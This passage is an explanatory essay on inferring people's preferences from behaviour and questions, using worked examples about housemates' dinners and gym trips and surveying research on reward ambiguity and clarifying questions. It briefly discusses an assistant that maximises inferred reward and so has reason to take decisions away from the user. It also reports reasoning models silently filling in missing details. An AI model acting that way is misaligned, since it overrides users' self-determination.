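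Skalse and Abate proved that optimal behaviour always identifies the best policies if the person takes each action tied for best at least some of the time. It doesn't always identify how the other policies rank, except in a trivial case with one state and two actions. If the person might always break ties the same way, even the full set of best policies can be uncertain. A reward of zero everywhere would then fit anything Dev did, just as complete indifference would fit any choice of dinner.

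Collecting more of the same data reduces a different kind of error. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of recorded sequences of behaviour. But their measure counts an error in the weights only to the extent that it affects how well the reward fits the behaviour. A thousand more evenings would make the estimate of Dev's 71 per cent very precise but would not rule out any of the three columns of the table.

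### What happens when the gym closes

Suppose the gym closes while Dev is at home, so that trying to move leaves him where he was. Under the original reward, staying and trying to move both give him zero, so he has no reason to prefer either. The second reward still gives 4.5 for each failed attempt. An assistant that used it to plan Dev's evenings would send him to a locked door every hour, for a total value of 45 under that reward. A model that treats Dev as a noisy chooser would predict that he tries the door 99 per cent of the time under the second reward, compared with 50 per cent under the original.

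The 4.5 was the discounted potential of the gym, which Dev was supposed to receive on arrival. He no longer arrives, but the table lists rewards only by state and action, so he still receives the 4.5 for trying. If the shaped reward also depended on the next state, a failed attempt would earn 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the problem would disappear. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward for a state and action can replace one that includes the next state, but only under one set of dynamics.

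Recording the next state would not be enough to fix the inference, though. While the gym was open, Dev never ended up at home after moving, so his behaviour did not limit what the reward for that outcome could be. An observer could have assigned it 4.5 or −1,000.

Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this problem. For all three standard models, if the dynamics change at all, even slightly and in a single state, some rewards that fit the observed behaviour are as far apart under the new dynamics as the paper's distance measure allows. Two such rewards can come arbitrarily close to ranking the policies in opposite orders.

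A change in the discount rate has the same effect, unless actions don't influence what happens next. With the rewards in the last column of the table and γ at 0.9, Dev's trip earns 45 and the discounted penalty for staying at the gym is 36, which leaves 9. If γ rises to 0.95, the penalty grows to 76 and Dev does best to stay at home, whereas with the original reward he would still go. A smaller change in γ would require a larger potential to reverse his choice, but his behaviour doesn't limit how large the potential can be.

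These worst-case results show that behaviour alone can't guarantee a reward that works elsewhere. An assistant might still happen to pick the first column, but it needs further evidence or assumptions to have good grounds for doing so.

### What narrows the ambiguity

One remedy is to observe the same person in different environments. Rawat and Rust report that Cao and colleagues proved that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if their dynamics differ enough. For Dev, a week with the gym closed would be enough. If he tries the door half the time, the second reward is wrong, because it predicts that he would try it 99 per cent of the time. The only potentials that fit both weeks have the same value at home and at the gym, so they only add a constant to every reward. The method assumes that Dev's tastes, patience and noise level stayed the same and that he knew the gym was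 closed.

Differences in patience can provide similar evidence. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both their rewards and their discount rates. Suppose another person has Dev's original reward but a γ of 0.5. Their better action leads by 0.5, so they choose it 62 per cent of the time. With the second reward, the lead would be 2.5 and the frequency 92 per cent. But the comparison works only if both people want the same things and differ in how far ahead they look. If the other person likes the gym less, the assistant could mistake a difference in taste for a difference in patience.

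Economists usually take a third route and fix the reward of one action in each state. In Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacement, and its payoff was the cost of a new engine. Kang shows how to recover the other rewards. The choice frequencies give the differences in Q between actions. Combining these with the known rewards gives an equation for the state values that has exactly one solution. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q then gives the other rewards.

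The result is only as accurate as the reward the researcher fixes. Suppose the assistant assumes that staying put always has a reward of 0, which is right at home but wrong at the gym. Dev stays at home 29 per cent of the time, and the logarithm of 0.29 is −1.24. The value of being at home therefore satisfies $V = 0.9V + 1.24$, which gives 12.4. The same calculation for the gym gives 3.4. The missing rewards are then 9 for going to the gym and −9 for leaving it. This amounts to shaping with a gym potential of 10. These rewards fit Dev's behaviour perfectly, but they would give him a reward of 9 for each failed attempt at the closed door. If the assistant had correctly fixed the reward for staying at the gym at 1, it would have recovered the original column.

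Kang calls the assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", since it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can lead to wrong predictions about new conditions even when the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Both are right, but the second point matters more for an assistant that has to handle changes such as a gym closing.

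It is sometimes reasonably safe to assume a fixed reward for an action. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues offer a more flexible version, where the researcher fixes the average reward of several actions in each state, for example by using separate data that include observed rewards.

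Restricting the form of the reward can also help. If Dev's reward depends only on where he is, moving and staying must earn the same in each place, and only the first of the three columns meets that condition. Fu and colleagues used this restriction in a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot by disabling two of its legs after training. According to Rawat and Rust, a method that only imitated the expert failed completely, while the robot with the inferred reward learned to crawl. Kang shows that the method's guarantee requires four conditions: a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic dynamics, suitably connected states, and training that reaches its exact optimum. If any of these fails, the ambiguity returns. The first is doubtful for people, who often care how they get somewhere as well as where they end up.

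Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour and try to shrink it. Several people demonstrate the same task imperfectly. The method takes as input an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keeps only the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding a person never enlarges the set, and shrinks it if that person enters new situations and has a tight enough limit. Under some conditions, their demonstrations can identify rewards that make the best policy optimal, even though none of the demonstrators comes close to that policy.

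Kim and colleagues assume that all the demonstrators have the same true reward, which may not hold for five housemates. If Dev wants to be at the gym and Chloe wants to be at home, tight limits would leave only rewards that rate the two options almost equally, such as one that is the same for every action everywhere. That kind of reward would fit both people's behaviour without describing what either of them wants. If the limit were looser for Chloe than for Dev, rewards that favour the gym could also remain, so whoever set the limits would have decided whose wishes counted for more.

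## Telling what a person wants from how the person errs

To infer Dev's rewards, the assistant needed a behavioural model that somebody had chosen in advance. The choice of model can reverse the result. Suppose Ana orders from the diner at eleven every night, although the Thai restaurant delivers until midnight. At least four ordinary explanations fit this behaviour.

| Explanation | What Ana wants | What goes wrong | What would help her |
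|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the diner | a burger | nothing | ordering the burger |
| She gives in to temptation | a lighter dinner | the burger wins when she is hungry | ordering for her earlier in the day |
| She thinks everything else is closed | Thai food | a false belief | telling her the opening hours |
| She orders out of habit | Thai food | she never looks at the other menus | showing her the other menus |

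Ana's log is the same in all four cases, but more observation could help tell them apart. If someone tells her that the Thai restaurant is open and she switches to it, she probably had a false belief. If the app moves the pizzeria to the top of the screen and she starts ordering pizza, habit becomes more likely.

Temptation is harder to establish. Suppose Ana asks the assistant at noon to order Thai food for that night, then cancels at eleven that night and gets a burger. The request may have been her real preference and the cancellation a lapse, or the request may have been wishful thinking and she knew what she wanted once she was hungry. The assistant could learn to predict both actions perfectly and still not know which one to help her with.

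### Every reward fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Ana's behaviour is the policy $\pi = p(R)$. The observer sees only $\pi$ and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it.

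They also suppose that the observer already knows Ana's whole policy, including what she would do after hearing the opening hours. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. In Ana's case, one such planner returns her policy whatever reward function it receives, so her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Watching Dev in a second environment could reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping, but new environments can't help here, because the observer already knows what Ana would do in all of them.

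Four of the pairs that fit her behaviour are especially important to the argument.

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for everything | ignores the reward and does what Ana does |
| 1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| the exact opposite of Ana's real one | the exact opposite of Ana's real one |

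Armstrong and Mindermann call the top three pairs degenerate. In the first, nothing matters to Ana; in the second, she never makes a mistake; in the third, she always does. The bottom pair reverses everything she wants. They define the opposite planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, so applying it to the opposite reward gives $p(-(-R))$, which is her real policy again. If the real Ana wants Thai food but gives in to burgers late at night, the reversed Ana wants burgers but acts against that preference all day, and gets a burger at eleven only by mistake.

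The assistant might look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever Ana wants. Define the regret of a policy as how far it falls short of the best policy under a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues (2017) the result that, for any policy π,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Whatever policy the assistant follows, under some reward function it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall possible. To see why, take the reward function with the widest gap, *D*, between its best and worst policies. If the assistant's policy falls *x* short of the best one, it falls at least *D* − *x* short under the opposite reward function, which makes the worst policy the best. The two shortfalls add up to at least *D*, so one of them must be at least half of *D*.

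### Why favouring simple explanations does not help

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that Occam's razor doesn't get around this impossibility result, although it gets around many others of this kind. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

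Any program that produces a planner and a reward fitting Ana's behaviour can be turned into a program for her policy by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and then picking the action with the highest reward. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. Reversing Ana's real pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the real one.

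Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the real pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to include the strength of each of Ana's biases in each situation. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Anyone describing the planner would also have to decide what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann offer their claim about complexity as a conjecture, since a formal definition of a reasonable pair would probably already solve the problem. The result about the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture.

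Whether an addition is short depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which Ana's real pair is the one-character program "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. To exclude such cases, the proofs apply only to languages that are *c*-reasonable for a small *c*, meaning that none of the conversions used in the proofs adds more than *c* to the length of a program. What makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question. Designing a language to favour Ana's real pair wouldn't help an assistant, though, because the designer would have to know that pair already.

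A small difference in length can still matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten bits change the odds by a factor of about a thousand. But there is no reason to expect such a small difference to favour the true explanation. The choice between the real pair and the reversed one could depend on whether the language makes it slightly easier to maximise a reward or to minimise a cost.

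Other measures of simplicity fail too. Counting running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them. In one such mixture, nothing matters to Ana on weekdays and she never makes a mistake at weekends.

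The assistant takes the reward out of the pair and acts on it alone, so a wrong division does harm even if the pair predicts Ana perfectly. A forecaster, by contrast, can use either of two divisions that predict the same observations. This difference is a reply to the objection that the argument proves too much, since a similar one would apply to any explanation with two parts, such as the laws of physics and the universe's starting conditions.

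### The assumptions people share

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has lapsed. If Ana deleted the diner's app every Sunday and reinstalled it every Monday night, most of her housemates would say she was trying to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements and often agree. Because the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

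Even the weak normative assumption that people generally move towards what they want rules out an Ana who always acts against her own preferences. But it is still consistent with Ana having wanted every burger she ever ordered, and the assistant can't use it to decide whether to follow her noon request or her cancellation at eleven.

The theorem therefore allows preferences to be inferred if someone supplies the assumptions that behaviour alone can't provide. Developers can supply them without noticing. If a developer picks examples of orders that people regretted and trains the assistant on them, the assistant will learn the developer's view of regret. That is probably harmless with late-night burgers, but it is riskier where judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

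They also give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, which beats every hand Bob could have except four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and her call fits two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he will.

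*Figuring out what Alice wants*, a LessWrong post about the same example, concedes that seeing more of Alice's life, such as how she responds when Bob flirts or what she tells her closest friends, would resolve the uncertainty. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we can interpret such behaviour only because we already assume a great deal about other people. They also suggest examining how Alice reaches her decision. A program that calculates from the cards would suggest that she wants money, and one that calculates from Bob's manner would suggest that she wants love. But the observer would need to know which parts of the program, or of a human brain, represent the cards and which represent Bob.

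### Building biases into the model

A more practical approach is to build specific errors into the behavioural model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this for false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, where a reward *d* steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a person's preference can reverse as the moment of choice approaches.

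Suppose a burger gives Ana 6 at once and −6 one step later, when she sleeps badly, while soup gives her 2 at once. Let *k* be 1. When she is about to order, the burger is worth 6 − 3 = 3, more than the soup's 2. Nine steps earlier, the burger was worth 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05 and the soup 0.2, so she planned to have soup. A naive planner doesn't foresee this reversal and keeps breaking her plans, while a sophisticated planner does and might delete the app.

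Evans and colleagues used a simple map with a vegetarian café and a donut store. One character takes the shortest path to the café, but passes the donut store and stops to eat there instead. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the store. Given the path, their algorithm calculates how probable each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting, noise and type of planner is.

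They ran three experiments to find out whether people explain such paths in the same way:

- In the first, 120 people rated possible explanations after seeing earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the short path and to avoiding temptation for the long one.
- In the second, people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for the short path and 40 for the long one. False beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations than temptation. The model's three highest-scoring explanations matched the people's top three.
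- In the third, 50 people saw a character choose the donut store twice and the café once, by the long route. Of these, 54 per cent thought the character preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59 per cent.

The last result is only 27 people out of 50, so it is weak evidence that people generally recognize that someone who chooses donuts may prefer something else. It does suggest that many people don't equate what someone wants with what they choose most often.

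These experiments use human judgement as the standard, so passing them shows that an algorithm matches people's normative assumptions, not that those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues call finding another standard a priority. Their model also treats the undiscounted total as what a person really wants. For Ana, that total is 0 for the burger and 2 for the soup, which favours the plan she made earlier. Most people would probably agree that she really wants the soup, but no path on a map could establish that.

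Later models describe people's limits in more detail. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) draws on the idea that people plan with a simplified picture of the world because their attention is limited. If Ana's picture leaves out the Thai restaurant, her orders are weak evidence of whether she likes its food. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets the number of steps a person looks ahead vary with the situation. It assumes that the same reward motivates near-sighted and far-sighted choices, which is also a normative assumption.

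Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps and had significant practical difficulties. The theorem applies to any attempt to learn both at once from behaviour alone. To avoid it, the observer needs either some tasks where the person's reward is already known or an assumption, such as that people are close to noisily rational.

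The assistant can also cause a person's errors. If it shows Ana a picture of a burger at five to eleven and she orders one, a model that treats her as rational will count this as evidence that she likes burgers. Armstrong and Mindermann propose a definition that would catch such cases. Under it, an action overrides a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour scores badly on that function. But there is no natural baseline, so failing to correct Ana's ordinary mistakes would count as overriding too. An assistant that only maximised her reward would have a reason to take the decision away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet account for self-determination.

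### Mistaking beliefs for wants

Rawat and Rust explain that a person's rewards and beliefs can't both be inferred from behaviour alone. In the example of Dev and the gym, his behaviour gives two numbers, his chance of moving from each place, but it depends on four rewards, four beliefs about where each action leads, and a discount rate. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, so they can estimate the beliefs from what actually happens. If Ana wrongly believes the Thai restaurant is closed, an assistant that makes this assumption would conclude that she knows it is open and doesn't want its food.

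If the reward is known, an observer can instead infer a person's beliefs from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving. From the directions of the players' serves, the researchers inferred what the players believed about their chances, but they still had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

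*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when an observer is wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the observer learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose Thai, sushi, pizza and the diner are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to Ana, but she orders from the diner because she believes nothing else is open. The assistant assumes she chose noisily among all four, with β at 1. It would expect someone with her rewards to pick the diner 3 per cent of the time, and someone with the reverse rewards 64 per cent of the time. Each order therefore multiplies the odds of the reversed ranking over the true one by about 20, and two orders multiply them by about 400.

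Some mistakes about options do less damage. If the assistant wrongly thought the diner was Ana's only option, it would simply learn nothing from her order. The paper suggests that designers who can't avoid such mistakes may be able to favour the less harmful ones.

### When the model is slightly wrong

No behavioural model will fit Ana exactly, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer with unlimited data but the wrong model of behaviour. They asked whether the inferred reward would have the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it would rank all policies the same way.

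The assumption that people choose optimally leaves no room for error. Boltzmann rationality, one of the two standard models of noisy choice, is much more tolerant and identifies the best policies as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others, whatever the exact frequencies. But it ranks all policies correctly only if the person actually follows the model and the observer is wrong at most about the noise level β. The maximum-entropy version has the same limit on ranking. Temptation and habit can violate even the milder condition, that the person takes the best actions most often, as with the user of the smart pantry.

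Under all three standard models, assuming the wrong discount rate or dynamics can produce an inferred reward whose best policies differ from those of the true reward, except in trivial cases. This test is strict because any difference counts as a failure, and Skalse and Abate expected small errors to do less harm. But when they measured the size of the error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that very mild misspecification could lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

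Suppose Ana chooses only between Thai and pizza, and the assistant assumes noisy choice with β at 1. If she orders pizza one night in a hundred, the inferred utility gap is log 99, or 4.6. If she orders it one night in ten thousand, the gap is 9.2. The share of nights she orders pizza differs by less than one percentage point between the two cases, but the inferred strength of her preference for Thai doubles.

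Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they designed them to do harm. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so a better model guarantees a tighter bound. They supported this with experiments on simulated and human data. The two sets of results are compatible because a worst case can be severe without being typical. The risk for an assistant depends on how closely its users' real biases resemble the harmful ones.

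*Human irrationality* (2021) compared several kinds of error in random decision problems and a driving task. When the observer knew how the simulated person erred, some errors made inference harder and others made it easier. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the errors did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

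### People who are still finding out what they want

A person who is still learning makes choices that look like errors but will change. If the assistant knows only that Ben's average shortfall is shrinking towards zero, it can predict his best option but may never recover his rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues predict that his best option is whatever he ordered last. With this rule, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the assistant's total shortfall will exceed Ben's by at most 1. His rewards can remain unknown because he might order pizza every night whether he likes only pizza or likes all four places equally.

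The assistant can learn more if Ben chooses noisily according to his current estimate of each place, and his estimates approach the truth. It can then infer his rewards from how often he has ordered from each place over the whole period. If he has ordered pizza twice as often as diner food, the inferred gap in reward is log 2, or about 0.7, when β is 1. His early experiments distort these frequencies, but they make up a shrinking share of his orders. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if Ben's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of nights, the assistant's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so its average error falls towards zero. The guarantee applies once Ben has tried every place, and it is weaker if he rarely orders from one of them. It also requires the assistant to know β.

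Even perfectly rational people can leave an observer uncertain about what they want. Suppose Chloe and Elif each choose between chicken curry, which scores 10 for taste and 0 for animal welfare, and tofu curry, which scores 4 and 10. Elif gives taste a weight of 0.7 and welfare 0.3, and is sure of those weights. Chloe thinks that only taste or only welfare should count but isn't sure which, and she gives taste a probability of 0.7. For both of them, chicken comes to 7 and tofu to 5.8. They would make the same choice whatever the scores were, as long as neither learned anything new about how much taste and welfare should count.

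If a good argument convinced Chloe that welfare was what mattered, she would switch to tofu, while Elif would keep ordering chicken. An assistant that knew of such an argument could help Chloe by telling her about it. It might recognise that Chloe is the unsure one because she reads about the subject whenever she can, or it could offer both of them the argument and see who changes her order. But if neither can learn more, their choices are identical, and the assistant would have to ask which of them is still unsure because it couldn't tell from any log.

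## Asking people and choosing the question

An assistant that asks people questions can learn things that no log of their behaviour contains. It could ask Chloe whether she is still unsure how much animal welfare matters, or ask Ana about a restaurant that hasn't opened yet. But an answer, like an action, is evidence of what a person wants only under certain assumptions.

| What the assistant asks for | Example | What it has to assume |
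|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | "Something light, and not too expensive" | Ana knows what she wants and can put it into words |
| Ratings | Thai 80, diner 60 | the numbers mean the same thing each time she gives them |
| Designed choices | "Thai or the diner?" | she would choose the same way if the food were really coming |
| Follow-up questions | "Is it the food or the delivery time that puts you off sushi?" | the assistant has thought of the right possibilities |

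*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes direct statements of preference as highly informative but sparse, which is why developers often rely on behaviour instead. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) says that language models tend to overgeneralise from instructions. If Ana writes that she likes trying new things, the assistant might order her something unfamiliar on a night when she is ill and wants soup.

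Interpreting answers also requires a behavioural model. Suppose the assistant shows Dev two one-hour clips that both start with him at home, one in which he stays in and one in which he walks to the gym. Under his original reward, neither clip earns him anything within the hour, so he will have no preference if he judges clips by the reward they contain. If he instead judges them by how good the decision was, he will tend to prefer the walk, which has a value of 9 against 8.1 for staying in. An algorithm that wrongly assumed he was judging by reward would then infer that he enjoys the walk itself. According to Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, most work on learning from people's comparisons makes that assumption.

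### Written instructions against past choices

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared instructions with choices. Each of their 267 subjects first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Some pairs offered a sure amount of money or a chance of a larger amount. The subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that would face similar problems on their behalf. They had at least a minute to write and could look back at their 13 choices. Their bonus could depend on the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which the agent tried to predict.

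The agent correctly predicted 74 per cent of the new choices from the old ones, 71 per cent from the instructions, and 65 per cent with no information about the person. Two old choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions, if they came from the harder problems or from those designed to reveal departures from expected utility theory. Two choices from easy problems raised accuracy only to 68 per cent, probably because most people answer those problems the same way.

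The difference seems to come from how people write. When Claude wrote instructions based on a subject's 13 choices, the agent's accuracy was 73 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from its accuracy when it used the choices directly. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as people's. Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar main results, although GPT-5.4's instructions were no better than the subjects' own.

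Choices worked better for 46 per cent of subjects and instructions for 28 per cent, with no difference for the rest. The subjects also decided which of the two the agent should use. Among those for whom it mattered, 56 per cent picked the better one, not significantly more than chance. An assistant therefore shouldn't rely on Ana to know whether her instructions or her past orders better reflect what she wants, but it could test both against her next few dinners.

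The developer's choice of model can also affect which source the agent follows. When the agent had both sources and they favoured different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time.

### What choices between lotteries can show

Lotteries suit this test because the prizes and probabilities are on the screen, so participants are unlikely to have false beliefs about the options. The experiment took about half an hour, so tastes had little time to change. The results show how well each source predicts similar choices about money, but not whether a log of someone's dinners would predict their food choices better than a description of their tastes. They also can't show which source to trust when the choices are themselves lapses. Ellis and Huang point out that temptation or a wish to look good can make a person's true preference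 unclear, and then it is hard to say which agent did better.

In principle, lotteries can also measure how much more Ana likes one place than another, but only if she weighs gambles by their expected utility. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Each must choose between a 50 per cent chance of getting into the new restaurant and a certain table at the mediocre one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate takes the certain table. Suppose the new restaurant is worth 1 and failing to get in is worth 0. An assistant that assumed expected utility would overlook Kate's caution and conclude that the mediocre restaurant was worth at least 0.5 to her, when it is worth less.

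Caution is hard to measure separately. In research that Clatterbuck and colleagues review, people avoided risk more when the payoffs were real than when they were hypothetical. Which people appeared most cautious also depended on the method used. But in a survey of about 22,000 Germans, answers to a simple question about willingness to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general attitude to risk and predicted what they did in experiments with real payoffs. People may be able to report a broad tendency even if they struggle to write instructions that cover particular cases.

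### What people say matters and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied a task closer to an assistant's everyday work. It used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people scored how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety in an AI's answers. Each person then held about six conversations. In each one, up to four language models answered the same opening message, and the person rated every answer. This produced 29,347 rated answers from 21 models.

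The ratings were most strongly associated with answer length, which the survey hadn't asked about. People who gave a quality high priority did not, on average, give higher ratings to answers that scored higher on a simple text measure of it, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants thought were strong on that quality. This suggests that the stated priorities were meaningful and that the text measures were poor measures of the qualities.

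Concrete requests were better evidence about concrete features than survey answers were. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, but the relative importance they assigned to the surveyed qualities didn't predict that weight. Similarly, an assistant would probably learn more about portion sizes by asking Ana whether she wants smaller portions than by asking whether she values moderation.

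Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher in a new conversation. A simple model fitted to everyone's ratings was right 65.8 per cent of the time. Of the personal information they added, a person's own concrete requests helped most, raising accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Stated priorities did not detectably improve the predictions, and demographic information made them worse. A more flexible model with no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

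People still differed in stable ways, especially over length, but six conversations were too few to estimate one person's weights. Estimates from one half of a person's conversations hardly correlated with those from the other half. The contrast with the nine-point gain in Ellis and Huang may also be smaller than it seems. Their 65 per cent baseline came from an agent that had no information about any subject, so a model fitted to other people's choices might have captured some of the gain. Even so, a pooled model can't do the assistant's job on a Friday, because it makes the same prediction for all five housemates and can't show where they disagree.

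### Choosing the question

With only a few answers to work from, the assistant has to choose its questions well. Ana's log left five orderings:

- Thai, pizza, diner, sushi
- Thai, diner, pizza, sushi
- Thai, diner, sushi, pizza
- diner, Thai, pizza, sushi
- diner, Thai, sushi, pizza

One way to score a question is by its expected information gain, the amount by which its answer should reduce uncertainty. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_k$ and Ana answers truthfully, the gain in bits is

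$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

An answer that rules out half of a set of equally likely orderings gives one bit of information. The table also assumes that the five orderings are equally likely.

| Question | Orderings that fit each answer | Information | Chance of then ordering her favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai or diner? | 3 and 2 | 0.97 bits | 100% |
| Pizza or sushi? | 3 and 2 | 0.97 bits | 60% |
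| Pizza or diner? | 1 and 4 | 0.72 bits | 60% |

If it asked nothing, the assistant would order Thai and be right 60 per cent of the time. Asking "Thai or diner?" would tell it which to order. Asking "Pizza or sushi?" would be just as informative but wouldn't help it choose. Thai comes first in two of the three orderings that remain if Ana says pizza, and in one of the two that remain if she says sushi, so neither answer gives the assistant a reason to order something else.

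The value of information measures this difference as the expected improvement in the result if the assistant hears the answer before acting. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses it as the starting point for deciding when to ask. If Ana's favourite is worth 1 and anything else 0, "Thai or diner?" has a value of 0.4 and the other two questions have none. On a night when only the pizzeria and the sushi bar are open, "pizza or sushi?" has a value of 0.4 and the others have none.

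Questions also take up people's time. If answering lowers Ana's utility by *c*, the assistant should ask "Thai or diner?" only if *c* is below 0.4. Sometimes it should order first and let her correct it. If changing a wrong order lowers her utility by *k*, ordering Thai straight away lowers it by 0.4*k* on average, because she would need to change the order in two cases out of five. Asking is then better only if *c* is below 0.4*k*.

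Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned this calculation into a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and simulates the answers to possible questions, and REVOIR then compares the value of asking with the value of acting. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR when users couldn't correct the answers, but they asked more clarifying questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification the longer they reasoned, and silently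 filled in the missing details.

Language models played the users in these experiments, so the results don't show how real people would react to being questioned. Because REVOIR looks only one question ahead, it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with another.

Developers can also train a model to ask a series of questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start with a full profile of a user, remove answers from it step by step, and train the model to ask questions that recover them. This suits an assistant that needs a general picture of someone before any particular decision comes up.

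If the assistant wants Ana's whole ordering, information gain is the more useful score. Starting with "Thai or diner?" takes 2.4 questions on average, compared with 2.6 when starting with "pizza or diner?". Ana answers Thai, which leaves three orderings. The assistant then asks "pizza or diner?" and she answers pizza, which leaves one ordering: Thai, pizza, diner, sushi. If she had answered diner, the assistant would have needed a third question.

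### What the house needs to know

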